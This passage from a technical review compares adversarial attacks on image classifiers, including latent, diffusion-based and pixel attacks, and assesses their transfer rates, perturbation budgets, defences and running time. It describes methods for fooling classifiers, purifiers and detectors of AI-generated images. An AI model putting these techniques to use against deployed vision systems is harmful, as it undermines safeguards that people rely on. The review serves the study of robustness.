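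Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* that earlier feature attacks were inefficient because, however many steps they took over pixels, the effect on the features was essentially that of a single step. P2FA therefore takes several steps on the features, then looks for pixels that produce the resulting features. Like LTA, it moves the search out of pixel space, but it needs no generative model.

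With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, P2FA averaged 83.4%, LTA 89.9% and DiffAttack, which optimises a diffusion model's latent, 51.1%. The gap was smaller with ResNet-152, at 92.4% for LTA and 90.6% for P2FA. The ResNet-152 averages include the surrogate itself, and without it LTA's falls to 91.5%. The scores on the individual victims show where LTA does better:

| Attack, from ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
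|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFA | 96.4% | 93.8% | 93.1% | 89.8% | 66.6% | 83.9% | 91.4% | 88.1% |
| DiffAttack | 68.1% | 56.4% | 54.7% | 54.9% | 43.1% | 56.5% | 57.9% | 56.9% |
| LTA | 99.2% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 94.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |

The last four networks are transformer-based, and LTA beats BFA on all of them, by 15 points on ViT. It trails BFA by about four points on three of the four convolutional networks. LTA's advantage here is in transferring from a convolutional surrogate to a different kind of architecture, which is usually harder.

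LTA's lead is far larger in the results from VGG-16. It averaged 98.4%, compared with 79.3% for ILPD, the best pixel attack. On ViT, LTA scored 93.7% and ILPD 32.9%. Shaar and colleagues suggest that VGG-16 has simple, generic features that most other networks share. But pixel attacks from VGG-16 transfer worse than those from the ResNets, which seems to conflict with that explanation. LTA's VGG-16 images also differ much more from the original photographs than its other images do.

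### Results under five defences

Shaar and colleagues also tested the images against an adversarially trained network and four other defences. Two of these are HGD, a trained denoiser, and NRP, a trained purifier. The third, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. The fourth, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model.

| Defence, attacked from ResNet-50 | LTA | BFA | P2FA | DiffAttack |
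|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.6% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| HGD | 91.3% | 77.4% | 67.5% | 38.5% |
| NRP | 77.3% | 57.7% | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| Randomised smoothing | 64.1% | 32.8% | 32.9% | 40.6% |
| DiffPure | 63.9% | 26.9% | 21.9% | 35.5% |

LTA's average success rate is 70.8%, 23 points higher than that of BFA, the next best attack. Its lead is about the same when ResNet-152 is the surrogate model, and 34 points when VGG-16 is. Against DiffPure, LTA's success rate is more than twice BFA's, even though LTA never optimises through a purifier.

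The gain against the adversarially trained network is smaller but probably real. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, even plain I-FGSM scored 39.7% against that defence. BFA and P2FA are only five points above that, while LTA is 18 points above.

### A budget that doesn't bind

Shaar and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of every attack's images, which makes it possible to check whether LTA kept to its budget. PSNR is computed from the root-mean-square (RMS) change in pixel values:

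$$\text{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\text{RMS change}}.$$

If no pixel value changes by more than 16 levels, the RMS change is at most 16 and the PSNR is at least $20\log_{10}(255/16) = 24.05$ decibels. LTA's images from ResNet-50 average 22.26 decibels, so some of them must break a 16-level limit. A large share probably do, because the average is so far below that minimum.

| Images, from ResNet-50 | PSNR | Corresponding RMS change | LPIPS | Judged original | Seconds per image |
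|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-FGSM | 25.86 dB | 13.0 levels | 0.323 | 19.2% | 0.53 |
| BFA | 26.88 dB | 11.5 levels | 0.271 | not tested | 2.15 |
| P2FA | 26.92 dB | 11.5 levels | 0.232 | 11.5% | 22.71 |
| DiffAttack | 23.31 dB | 17.4 levels | 0.124 | 57.0% | 68.42 |
| LTA | 22.26 dB | 19.7 levels | 0.235 | 19.0% | 38.14 |
| Encoded and decoded, no attack | 25.98 dB | 12.8 levels | 0.118 | not tested | not reported |

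An unusual way of computing PSNR can't easily explain this. All six pixel attacks score between 24.89 and 27.82 decibels across the three surrogates, just above the theoretical minimum, as expected if they use much of a 16-level budget. A result below 24.05 requires at least one image over the limit, whether the figure averages the PSNR of each image or comes from the average squared error.

LTA's mean squared change to an image is about three times P2FA's. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the changes are larger still, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 18.75 decibels, or an RMS change of 29 levels. LTA transfers almost perfectly from VGG-16, but the size of the changes may explain this more than VGG's features do.

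Part of the excess is compression error, which does not help the attack. Encoding and decoding a photograph loses fine detail, which changes the image by an RMS of 12.8 levels before any optimisation. If this error is roughly independent of what the attack adds, the attack itself contributes about 15 levels. That is still more than the 11.5 levels of P2FA and BFA, but the difference is smaller than in the raw figures.

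The reconstruction error also casts doubt on Shaar and colleagues' conclusion that smaller budgets can give comparable transfer. They varied the budget in the penalty from 4 to 32 levels and found that LTA's average success stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9%. But an image within 4 levels of the original has a PSNR of at least 36 decibels, and one within 8 levels at least 30. The autoencoder reaches only 26 without any attack, so LTA can't have stayed within either limit. The penalty probably hardly restrains the attack at any setting. An enforced budget matters a great deal, as PRAFAttack's sharp drop at 8 levels showed.

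There are two fairly easy ways to make the comparison more equal. One is to give the pixel attacks a larger budget. If P2FA's changes grow in proportion, a budget of about 27 levels would match LTA's RMS change. The other is to hold LTA to 16 levels by using only the difference that the attack makes, as Khine and colleagues did with their latent attack, and clipping it:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\big(\mathcal{D}(z) - \mathcal{D}(\mathcal{E}(x))\big).$$

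This removes the reconstruction error and guarantees the limit. The clipping might weaken the attack considerably because the optimisation did not include it, but one could add it to the loop. Shaar and colleagues mention stricter enforcement of constraints only as future work.

### What the parts contribute

Shaar and colleagues also ran LTA with some of its parts removed:

| Version, from ResNet-50 | Average success | PSNR | LPIPS |
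|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2% | 25.98 dB | 0.118 |
| Latent optimisation | 96.8% | 19.87 dB | 0.369 |
| with penalty | 96.5% | 20.24 dB | 0.363 |
| with EOT | 98.1% | 19.31 dB | 0.387 |
| with smoothing | 82.0% | 22.98 dB | 0.204 |
| with EOT and smoothing | 90.3% | 22.06 dB | 0.237 |
| with all three (LTA) | 89.9% | 22.26 dB | 0.235 |

The first row is a control. Its 10.2% shows that the autoencoder's own distortion causes few errors, so the optimisation is responsible for nearly all of the success.

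Optimising the latent code alone succeeds more often than the full method but produces visibly worse images. Stronger smoothing improves image quality but lowers the average success rate, from 97.8% with a blur of $\sigma = 0.3$ to 82.3% with $\sigma = 1.2$. The default is $\sigma = 0.5$. Increasing the number of steps from 50 to 200 steadily raises the success rate and worsens image quality.

The penalty improves PSNR by less than half a decibel and changes the success rate by less than half a percentage point. Small effects like these are to be expected if the budget barely constrains the attack.

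Shaar and colleagues call EOT the main driver of transfer. It adds 1.3 points to plain latent optimisation, which has almost no room to improve, and 8.3 points once smoothing has weakened the attack. But EOT also makes the perturbations larger. Across all the versions they tested, success falls in almost exactly the order that PSNR rises, from about 98% near 19.5 decibels to 82% near 23. Perturbation size predicts success about as well as the choice of components does, so some of the gain attributed to EOT may come from larger perturbations.

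A more basic gap in the ablation is that every attack it tests optimises the latent code. None applies the same loss, 150 steps and random transformations directly to the pixels. The results therefore show that latent optimisation works well, but not that it works better than the same optimisation over pixels.

All of these attacks are also untargeted. AutoZOOM, which also searched the latent space of an autoencoder trained only for reconstruction, did far worse on targeted attacks than on untargeted ones. Stable Diffusion's decoder is much more capable, but it is still unknown whether it can produce strong targeted perturbations within a comparable budget.

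### The low-frequency explanation

Shaar and colleagues attribute LTA's transferability to the decoder's tendency to produce low-frequency changes, which vary slowly across the image, rather than high-frequency changes, which alternate from one pixel to the next. Each position in the latent code governs a patch of pixels, so moving it tends to alter the whole patch coherently. If different architectures are more alike in their sensitivity to low-frequency changes than to high-frequency ones, low-frequency changes should transfer better. They should also be harder for a purifier to separate from the picture.

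LTA's changes to an image have their energy closer to the lowest frequencies than those of any other attack tested, and that energy falls off more steeply. This comparison uses the Fourier spectra of the differences between 100 original photographs and their adversarial versions. Maps of the changes also show that LTA's are concentrated on the main object, while the pixel attacks spread texture over the whole frame.

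The measurement supports the claim about what the perturbations look like. It is weaker evidence that the decoder is the reason, because the full method also blurs the latent code and averages over resized images, and either step could push an attack towards low frequencies. The measurement also does not test whether low frequencies cause the transfer. Testing that would require removing the low or high frequencies from LTA's perturbations and measuring the attack's success again.

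Guo (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, had already proposed restricting black-box searches to low frequencies, mainly to save queries. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, ran the kind of controlled test that LTA lacks. They attacked with MI-FGSM under a hard budget of 16 levels but restricted the perturbation to certain frequencies. One setting kept 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 frequency components, about 18%. They compared the lowest components with equally large sets of middle, high and randomly chosen ones, so a smaller search space alone could not explain any advantage of low frequencies.

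The low frequencies always did best of the four. Against defended models, they also beat the unrestricted attack by a wide margin, and four preprocessing defences from a 2017 competition added almost no protection. But restricting the attack to low frequencies did not help it transfer between undefended, normally trained networks.

Low frequencies could well explain why LTA does so well against denoisers and purifiers, but they are a less convincing explanation for its lead on undefended models. Sharma and colleagues ran their undefended tests on a convolutional network, though, while LTA's lead is on transformers.

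The benchmark by Wang and colleagues offers some evidence on transformers. It includes TIM, an attack close to MI-FGSM with a Gaussian blur applied to the gradient, which suppresses high frequencies. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the blur raises success against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3% but lowers average success on the four transformer-based networks from 22.8% to 18.5%. So favouring low frequencies again helps against a purifier but not against undefended models, even transformers. TIM is a crude filter, and LTA's changes may have other properties that matter, such as following the outlines of objects, but the larger perturbations are the simpler explanation.

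LTA's own smoothing results also cast some doubt on the explanation that the attack succeeds because its changes are broad. If that were so, blurring in latent space should reduce success only slightly, yet it lowers success by almost 15 points. Shaar and colleagues accept that strong smoothing removes components the attack needs. But smoothing also makes the changes smaller, so the drop doesn't show whether the explanation is right.

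DiffAttack also produces its images from a diffusion model's latent space, but it transfers poorly. Shaar and colleagues take this to mean that a generative model is not enough and that the optimisation must also search for changes that carry over between architectures.

### How visible the changes are

In a user study, eight people judged whether individual images were original or modified. The set contained 50 clean photographs and 50 images from each of four attacks. The participants rated 91.5% of the clean photographs as original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images, 19.2% of GI-FGSM's, 19.0% of LTA's and 11.5% of P2FA's. GI-FGSM is a pixel attack that first takes a few large steps to set its momentum. If everyone judged every image, LTA and GI-FGSM differ by a single answer.

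People therefore noticed LTA's changes about as easily as those of an ordinary pixel attack, even though LTA's are smooth. Sharma and colleagues had already found that low-frequency perturbations are visible at 16 levels, and many of LTA's are larger. Shaar and colleagues acknowledge that eight participants are too few to establish small differences, but the gap between DiffAttack and the rest is large enough to trust.

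The perceptual distance, LPIPS, gives much the same ranking. LTA scores 0.235, about the same as P2FA and better than the other pixel attacks, while DiffAttack scores 0.124. LTA has the worst PSNR in the comparison but a relatively good LPIPS, which means that its changes are large but smooth.

### Stronger pixel attacks and running time

LTA's baselines seem to have been run correctly. For BFA, P2FA and DiffAttack from ResNet-50, Wang and colleagues report scores within 1.2 points of those from Shaar and colleagues on four of the five defences. The scores differ a lot only on NRP, perhaps because Shaar and colleagues average them over several victim models. The close agreement also makes it reasonable to compare LTA with other attacks in the benchmark.

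In that comparison, OPS, the strongest untargeted attack in the benchmark, scores higher than LTA on all seven undefended networks that both sources used as unseen victims, including ViT, where it reaches 90.6%. It also scores higher under all five defences, with 88.9% against DiffPure compared with LTA's 63.9%. DRA, which fine-tunes its surrogate first, also beats LTA under every defence. OPS works on pixels within a hard budget of 16 levels, so an attacker evidently needs neither a generative model nor a relaxed budget to get this level of transfer.

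*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OPS, which treats a surrogate with a transformation applied to its input as a slightly different model. At each step, OPS shifts the image by $N_e$ random perturbations of various sizes, applies $N_p$ random transformations to each shifted copy, and averages the gradients. This is a more computationally intensive version of the EOT that LTA uses, without the decoder.

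That averaging can take a lot of computation. Over $T$ steps, OPS needs $T(N_p N_e + 1)$ backward passes through the surrogate. With ten steps and 30 samples of each kind, the largest setting that Guo and colleagues plot, it needs 9,010 passes. LTA's 150 steps with four transformations need about 600, plus the passes through the decoder. Wang and colleagues give each attack's settings only in their code, so their scores alone don't show how much computation OPS used to beat LTA.

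Shaar and colleagues timed their own attacks on a Tesla V100 graphics card. LTA took 38 seconds per image, about 18 times as long as BFA, 1.7 times as long as P2FA and a little over half as long as DiffAttack. At those speeds, a test set of 1,000 images would take ten and a half hours with LTA and 36 minutes with BFA.

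## DiffAttack and ACA, optimisation of a diffusion model's latents

LTA optimises a latent code and decodes it straight into an image. DiffAttack and ACA, which both appeared in May 2023, optimise a noisier latent that Stable Diffusion then denoises, so the diffusion model shapes the result. Neither attack has a pixel budget. In its first tests, DiffAttack transferred about as well as contemporary pixel attacks, or better, and its images looked cleaner. But in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, it averages 48.19%, compared with 91.2% for the best pixel attack. ACA does slightly better than DiffAttack in a later retest, but it can change a photograph so much that the result only vaguely resembles the original.

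### Attacks without a pixel budget

An unrestricted attack requires the image to look natural instead of limiting how much each pixel can change. The usual argument for this is that a per-pixel limit is a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Repainting a wall in another plausible colour changes many pixel values greatly and may go unnoticed, while faint speckle within a limit of 16 levels per pixel is often visible. Adversarial training also typically uses a particular limit, so an attack without that limit tests the defence on changes it was not trained to resist.

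Researchers disagree about what "natural" requires. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) allows large, visible modifications as long as they do not affect how a person would normally read the image. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set a stricter standard. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, the model must get it wrong after getting the original right, and people must find altered images about as real as unaltered ones:

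$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big| \le \Delta.$$

Here $R_H$ is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, and $\Delta$ is a small tolerance. An obviously edited picture of a dog can meet the competition's standard but fail this one.

Dropping the budget also changes what a success rate means. If no pixel value changes by more than 16 levels, a dog almost certainly remains a dog, so counting the classifier's errors is enough. Without a limit, an attack can turn the dog into a cat and be counted as a success even though the classifier correctly answers "cat". Only people can settle such cases. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018), an early work in this area, asked annotators to label 100 generated images for each pair of source and target classes. It cautions that its success rates are not directly comparable with those of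 small-perturbation attacks. The original tests of DiffAttack and ACA had no such check and relied on automatic measures of image quality.

### How DiffAttack works

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, begin by turning the photograph into a noisy latent with DDIM inversion. They run Stable Diffusion with 20 denoising steps but invert only five of them, so the latent $z_t$ keeps the layout of the picture. Inverting more steps would give the attack more freedom but distort the image more. Without the attack's other safeguards, inverting ten steps instead of five raised the FID from 66.7 to 97.9.

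The attack then adjusts $z_t$ for 30 rounds. In each round it denoises the latent through the five steps, decodes the result $x'$, passes it to the surrogate and follows the gradient all the way back to $z_t$. The objective has three terms:

$$\min_{z_t}\; -\alpha\, J\big(f(x'),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(A(z_t, c)\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\big\|S(z_t) - S(z_t^{\text{fix}})\big\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the surrogate's usual classification loss. The second acts on cross-attention, the part of the denoising network that links image positions to words in the caption $c$, which is the name of the correct class. For a photograph of a dog, the averaged attention map $A$ is strong on the dog and weak elsewhere. Minimising its variance spreads the attention evenly, so the network no longer connects the word with the object. Chen, Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as a second,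 implicit surrogate and expect an image that disrupts it to cause errors in other classifiers too.

The last term preserves the layout by keeping the self-attention maps, $S$, close to those of an untouched copy of the latent, $z_t^{\text{fix}}$. These maps measure how strongly each position in the image relates to every other position. Before changing the latent, DiffAttack also tunes the embedding of the empty prompt so that the untouched latent reconstructs the photograph well.

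Image-editing tools usually change the text prompt instead of the latent, but this worked badly as a transfer attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, changing the prompt's embedding fooled the surrogate as often as changing the latent did. However, ten other classifiers still averaged 80.1% accuracy on the resulting images, compared with 65.4% for the latent version.

### The 2023 transfer results

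Chen, Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at 224 by 224 pixels and measured the average accuracy of the ten classifiers other than the surrogate, which was roughly 89% before the attacks. The pixel attacks had a budget of 16 levels and ran for ten steps. The table compares DiffAttack with the strongest pixel attack for each surrogate. S²I-FGSM and PI-FGSM are refinements of iterative FGSM.

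| Surrogate | Best pixel attack | Accuracy left | FID | DiffAttack, accuracy left | DiffAttack, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | S²I-FGSM | 40.9% | 79.8 | 39.2% | 62.6 |
| VGG-19 | S²I-FGSM | 49.0% | 82.9 | 38.2% | 63.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | MI-FGSM | 49.9% | 76.4 | 40.5% | 62.9 |
| Inception-v3 | PI-FGSM | 58.4% | 92.5 | 65.4% | 62.3 |
| ConvNeXt | S²I-FGSM | 20.5% | 99.4 | 22.2% | 73.3 |
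| Swin | PI-FGSM | 40.6% | 89.7 | 38.8% | 65.5 |

DiffAttack transfers better from four of the six surrogates, but the margin is clear only for VGG-19 and MobileNetV2. Its FID is much lower throughout.

These pixel attacks are mostly single techniques, and attackers usually combine several. With VGG-19 as the surrogate model, S²I-FGSM combined with momentum and random resizing reduced accuracy to 26.2%, compared with 38.2% for DiffAttack. When Chen, Chen and colleagues removed the controls that preserve the layout, DiffAttack reduced accuracy to 25.5%, but its FID rose from 63.9 to 96.2, compared with 104.5 for the combined attack. Much of DiffAttack's advantage in image quality therefore disappears when it is about as strong as the combined attack.

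It also did better than the trained generators in the comparison. The best of these, attacking from VGG-19, left 50.2% accuracy, though with a budget of only 10 levels.

Targeted attacks hardly transferred. DiffAttack made unseen models predict the target class on 0.1% of images. A learning rate ten times higher raised this to 3.7%, with an FID of 147.2. None of the pixel attacks exceeded 0.6%, but if they kept their ten-step settings, this is weak evidence of how well they can transfer, since Zhao and colleagues had shown that targeted attacks need hundreds of steps.

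### How much the diffusion model contributes

Chen, Chen and colleagues used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and applied the same optimisation directly to pixels, a control that the LTA ablations lack. The pixel attack, with the same number of rounds and a 16-level limit, reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers to 74.5%. The latent attack, without the cross-attention term, reduced it to 66.5%. The gap was wider on four adversarially trained networks, whose accuracy was 68.0% under the pixel attack and 46.9% under the latent attack.

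This is decent evidence that optimising the latent helps, especially against defended models. But the pixel version had to stay within a hard 16-level limit, which DiffAttack's changes exceeded in the LTA tests. The pixel version also didn't use momentum. MI-FGSM, which does, beat DiffAttack on the undefended classifiers, reducing their accuracy to 60.6%. DiffAttack still did better on the four adversarially trained networks, where accuracy averaged 47.8% under DiffAttack and 56.3% under MI-FGSM.

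The cross-attention term adds little. Including it lowered the accuracy of undefended classifiers under attack from 66.5% to 65.4%, and against adversarially trained networks the full attack did about one point worse than the version without the term. Adding a second classifier as a surrogate helps far more. When DiffAttack used ResNet-50 alongside VGG-19 and dropped the cross-attention term, accuracy on nine other networks fell from 40.1% to 27.1%. The diffusion model is therefore a weak surrogate, at least when the attack uses it through its attention maps.

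Chen, Chen and colleagues also expected DiffAttack's changes to survive purification, because the latent has already passed through denoising steps that act much like a purifier. DiffPure restored 13.9 points of Inception-v3's accuracy on DiffAttack's images and 38.4 points on MI-FGSM's. But it restored only 14.8 points on images from Natural Color Fool (NCF), which recolours parts of a photograph without using a diffusion model. Large, smooth changes may be enough to survive DiffPure, as the research on low frequencies also suggests.

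### ACA and the skipped gradient

*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li et al., 2023) introduced the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA). A 2026 survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, describes ACA as an extension of DiffAttack, although the two appeared in the same month. ACA differs from DiffAttack mainly in that it inverts the photograph through the whole chain, to the starting noise $z_T$, and does not compute the true gradient.

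The first stage makes sure that the noise can reproduce the photograph. A captioning model writes a prompt $C$, and DDIM inversion records the latents $z_0^*, \dots, z_T^*$ along the way. Stable Diffusion's usual exaggeration of the prompt would magnify small errors in the inversion, so ACA learns a separate empty-prompt embedding $\varnothing_t$ for every step, so that denoising retraces the recorded path:

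$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\; \big\|z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,\, t,\, C,\, \varnothing_t)\big\|_2^2.$$

The second stage optimises a change $\delta$ to the noise, with each entry limited to $\kappa$ in magnitude, to maximise the surrogate's loss minus a small penalty on the squared difference from the original. Because $\kappa$ limits the change to the latent, it does not guarantee a limit on the change to individual pixels.

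By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the starting noise is a long product:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_T} = \frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}.$$

Every factor after the first requires a backward pass through the entire denoising network, whose intermediate results must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches them. Chen, Li and colleagues found that the full chain did not fit in memory, and *SCA* (2024), a later attack of the same kind, had the same problem.

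ACA replaces the product with a constant, a shortcut called the skip gradient. If the noise $\eta$ in the noising formula stays fixed, then

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

which is about 14.58 at the noisiest step.

The skip gradient is a drastic approximation because it treats the noise as fixed, although the network predicts it from the latent during denoising. Replacing 14.58 with any other positive constant would give the same update, because ACA divides each gradient by its own size and then keeps only the sign of the running sum. In effect, the attack computes how the finished latent should change and applies that change to the starting noise.

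Chen, Li and colleagues compared ACA with eight earlier unrestricted attacks, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and both convolutional and transformer-based target models. They report average improvements of 13.3% to 50.4% on normally trained models and 16.8% to 48.0% on defences. None of the eight attacks worked within a pixel budget, so these results don't show whether ACA beats a strong pixel attack.

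### Retests of transfer and image quality

*Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retests both attacks and compares them with its own method, HAM, and with older attacks such as DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image. The table shows the average success rate on the nine classifiers other than the surrogate. These classifiers misclassify about 12% of the photographs even when they are unaltered, and those errors count as successes.

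| Surrogate | DIM | DiffAttack | ACA | HAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.4% | 60.4% | 63.9% | 66.6% |
| MobileNetV2 | 40.7% | 59.4% | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 42.1% | 34.5% | 62.3% | 56.1% |
| Swin | 43.4% | 59.7% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| LPIPS, range | 0.38–0.41 | 0.22–0.24 | 0.71–0.73 | 0.20–0.21 |

DiffAttack's original results hold up well. Its 60.4% from ResNet-50 almost matches the 60.8% that its 2023 score implies. Its average in the 2026 benchmark, also mainly with ResNet-50, is low partly because that average includes five defences. But even GRA, a fairly simple pixel attack, scores 67.9% there, so stronger pixel attacks have overturned the 2023 ranking.

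ACA's success rate on other models hardly depends on the surrogate, staying between 61.6% and 63.9% even when the surrogate is Inception-v3, from which DiffAttack and most pixel attacks transfer poorly. On the surrogates themselves it reaches only 73.8% to 84.6%. An attack that exploited a surrogate's particular weaknesses should show a wider gap between the surrogate and other models. ACA may succeed largely because it changes the picture so much that any classifier would have difficulty labelling it correctly. Random changes to the latent within the same limit would test this, but neither paper reports that control in its main results.

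Other measurements point to very large changes. *SCA* reports that ACA's images have a structural similarity index (SSIM) of 0.51, where 1 means identical, and a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 11.0 decibels. That ratio corresponds to a typical change of about 72 levels per pixel value, around four times DiffAttack's.

People notice the changes from both attacks. Fazlija and colleagues recruited 50 people per diffusion attack, and each person rated 50 real and 50 altered images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). DiffAttack's images averaged −1.39, compared with 1.00 for the real photographs in the same test. ACA's images averaged −1.16, compared with 0.72. Both gaps were far larger than the 0.2 the researchers allowed. DiffAttack's images often had unnaturally smooth textures or damaged lettering. Fazlija and colleagues describe ACA's as entirely new images with an abstract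 version of the main object.

The attacks in that study had to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which may have required larger changes than usual. This might explain why DiffAttack did better in the small LTA study, where people mistook 57% of its images for originals.

Automatic scores are a poor substitute for these ratings. Fazlija and colleagues computed a Fréchet distance, the same kind of measure as FID but based on a different network. NCF's recoloured images had the best score of six attacks, although people rated them the most obviously modified. Such a score compares the statistics of two collections of images, so it can miss a glaring fault in each picture. DiffAttack's good FID is therefore weak evidence that its changes are hard to see.

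### Better transfer and less drift

An unrestricted attack has to produce an image that looks like the original and fools unseen models, two aims that conflict. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) starts from this conflict. Its attack, APA, aggregates gradients over several diffusion steps.

APA seems to transfer much better than DiffAttack. In the comparison by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, its APA-GC version reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 17.7%. The average for DiffAttack, across the six surrogates above, is about 41%, apparently with the same photographs and classifiers. The surrogates may differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The better transfer also comes with some loss of image quality, as APA-GC's FID was 72.0 and DiffAttack's averages about 65.

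*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adds standard techniques from pixel attacks to latent optimisation. Each round decodes the latent, applies random flips, crops and rotations, sums the losses of several surrogates and updates the latent with momentum. The method drops DiffAttack's cross-attention term so that it also works for tasks whose classes the diffusion model cannot recognise. The attack starts with a small limit on the latent change and raises it gradually to keep the distortion low.

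The attack optimises the latent only one or two steps from the end of a 20-step chain, which makes it similar to *Latent Transfer Attack*.

Pei and colleagues' framework won a 2025 competition to make detectors of AI-generated images accept synthetic pictures as real. The score multiplied each success by the SSIM between the original and altered pictures. They scored 2,740 points and the runner-up 2,709. In a separate test, images made against ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 every time, with an SSIM of 0.78. A "traditional" pixel attack succeeded on 15.35% of images at a similar SSIM and on 43.38% with the full 16-level budget. Pei and colleagues do not name that attack, so the gap is hard to interpret. Their narrow win over twelve other teams is better evidence of how the framework compares with strong alternatives. They give no running times.

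HAM addresses drift, the build-up of small errors during denoising. DiffAttack and ACA change one latent and then let denoising run without correction. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared the network's noise predictions along clean and attacked paths and found that the two move further apart with every step. HAM inverts 12 steps of a 30-step chain and makes a small change at each step on the way back. To choose the change, it simulates the rest of the denoising, computes the surrogate's loss on the resulting image and follows the gradient back to the current latent $z_t$:

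$$\hat z_t = z_t + s_t\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\Pi_\perp(g_t)\big), \qquad s_t = s_T\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_T}}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient with momentum, and $\Pi_\perp$ removes its component along the predicted noise to keep the attack from working against the denoising. Taking the sign afterwards can bring some of that component back. The step size $s_t$ shrinks as the latent gets cleaner.

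HAM then corrects the latent by giving each channel the mean and spread it had in the clean latent $z_t^*$ from the same step:

$$\hat z_t \leftarrow \mu(z_t^*) + \sigma(z_t^*)\,\frac{\hat z_t - \mu(\hat z_t)}{\sigma(\hat z_t)}.$$

It also denoises without a text prompt, applying self-attention twice where Stable Diffusion normally uses the caption. In the ablation, this change lowered the FID from 69.7 to 62.9 but did not improve transfer, whereas momentum and the projection did.

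Wang, Wang and colleagues report that HAM improves transferability by 10% to 20% in relative terms. Its lead over DiffAttack is 6.2 percentage points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 8.3 with MobileNetV2, 3.7 with Swin and 21.7 with Inception-v3, the surrogate on which DiffAttack is weakest. Against eight defences, HAM's average success rate is 67.1%, compared with 62.1% for ACA and 60.7% for DiffAttack. HAM is a real improvement on ACA, since it transfers at least as well from three of the four surrogates with far smaller visible changes. However, the pixel attacks in the comparison date from 2019 or earlier, so the results do not show that HAM can compete with current ones.

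The figures for DiffPure also need care. Wang, Wang and colleagues measured 78.0% for DiffAttack from ResNet-50, while Shaar and colleagues measured 35.5%, possibly because the two studies put different classifiers behind the purifier.

### The cost of differentiating through denoising

A pixel attack differentiates only through the surrogate. A latent attack that computes the true gradient must also differentiate through every denoising step it uses. Its memory use grows with the number of steps unless the attack recomputes intermediate results, which takes more time. All measurements below are from an RTX 3090 graphics card. BIA is a trained generator.

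| Attack | Seconds per image | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| BIA | 0.01 | 242 MB |
| MI-FGSM | 0.2 | 302 MB |
| S²I-FGSM | 5.5 | 305 MB |
| HAM | 21.6 | not reported |
| DiffAttack | 29.9 | 14,083 MB |
| ACA | over 200 | not reported |

DiffAttack takes about 150 times as long as MI-FGSM and uses 47 times as much memory, even though it goes through only five denoising steps. A test set of 1,000 images would take a little over eight hours with DiffAttack, under four minutes with MI-FGSM and more than two days with ACA.

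ACA is the slowest, even though its skip gradient avoids the backward pass through the denoising chain. This saves memory, but each round still denoises the latent from pure noise to a finished picture, and ACA must learn an embedding for each step before the attack starts. HAM is faster than DiffAttack partly because its chain gets shorter. Its simulated denoising takes 12 steps the first time, 11 the next and so on, for a total of 78, compared with 150 for DiffAttack's 30 rounds of five steps.

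An attack can avoid differentiating through the denoising by using the diffusion model only as a source of extra pictures. SDAM, a method from 2023, uses samples from Stable Diffusion to augment the input of a pixel attack. Because the attack still optimises pixels, it can keep an ordinary perturbation budget. For future work, Chen, Chen and colleagues suggested repeatedly adding noise to the image and denoising it with fresh randomness, then using the slightly different copies as augmentations.

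## AdvDiffVLM and TRAIL, a diffusion model steered or retrained for each image

AdvDiffVLM adds surrogate gradients to the diffusion model's noise prediction at every denoising step, while TRAIL retrains the denoising network for each image. DiffAttack and ACA instead optimise a latent and then let the diffusion model denoise it as usual. In 2024, AdvDiffVLM beat the strongest pixel attacks on VLMs in its tests, but newer pixel attacks succeed more often and change the image less. TRAIL transfers between classifiers better than DiffAttack does, by 4 to 13 points depending on the surrogate. The usual explanation is that TRAIL's images match the distribution of real ones, but no experiment has tested this directly.

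### Adding surrogate gradients to the score

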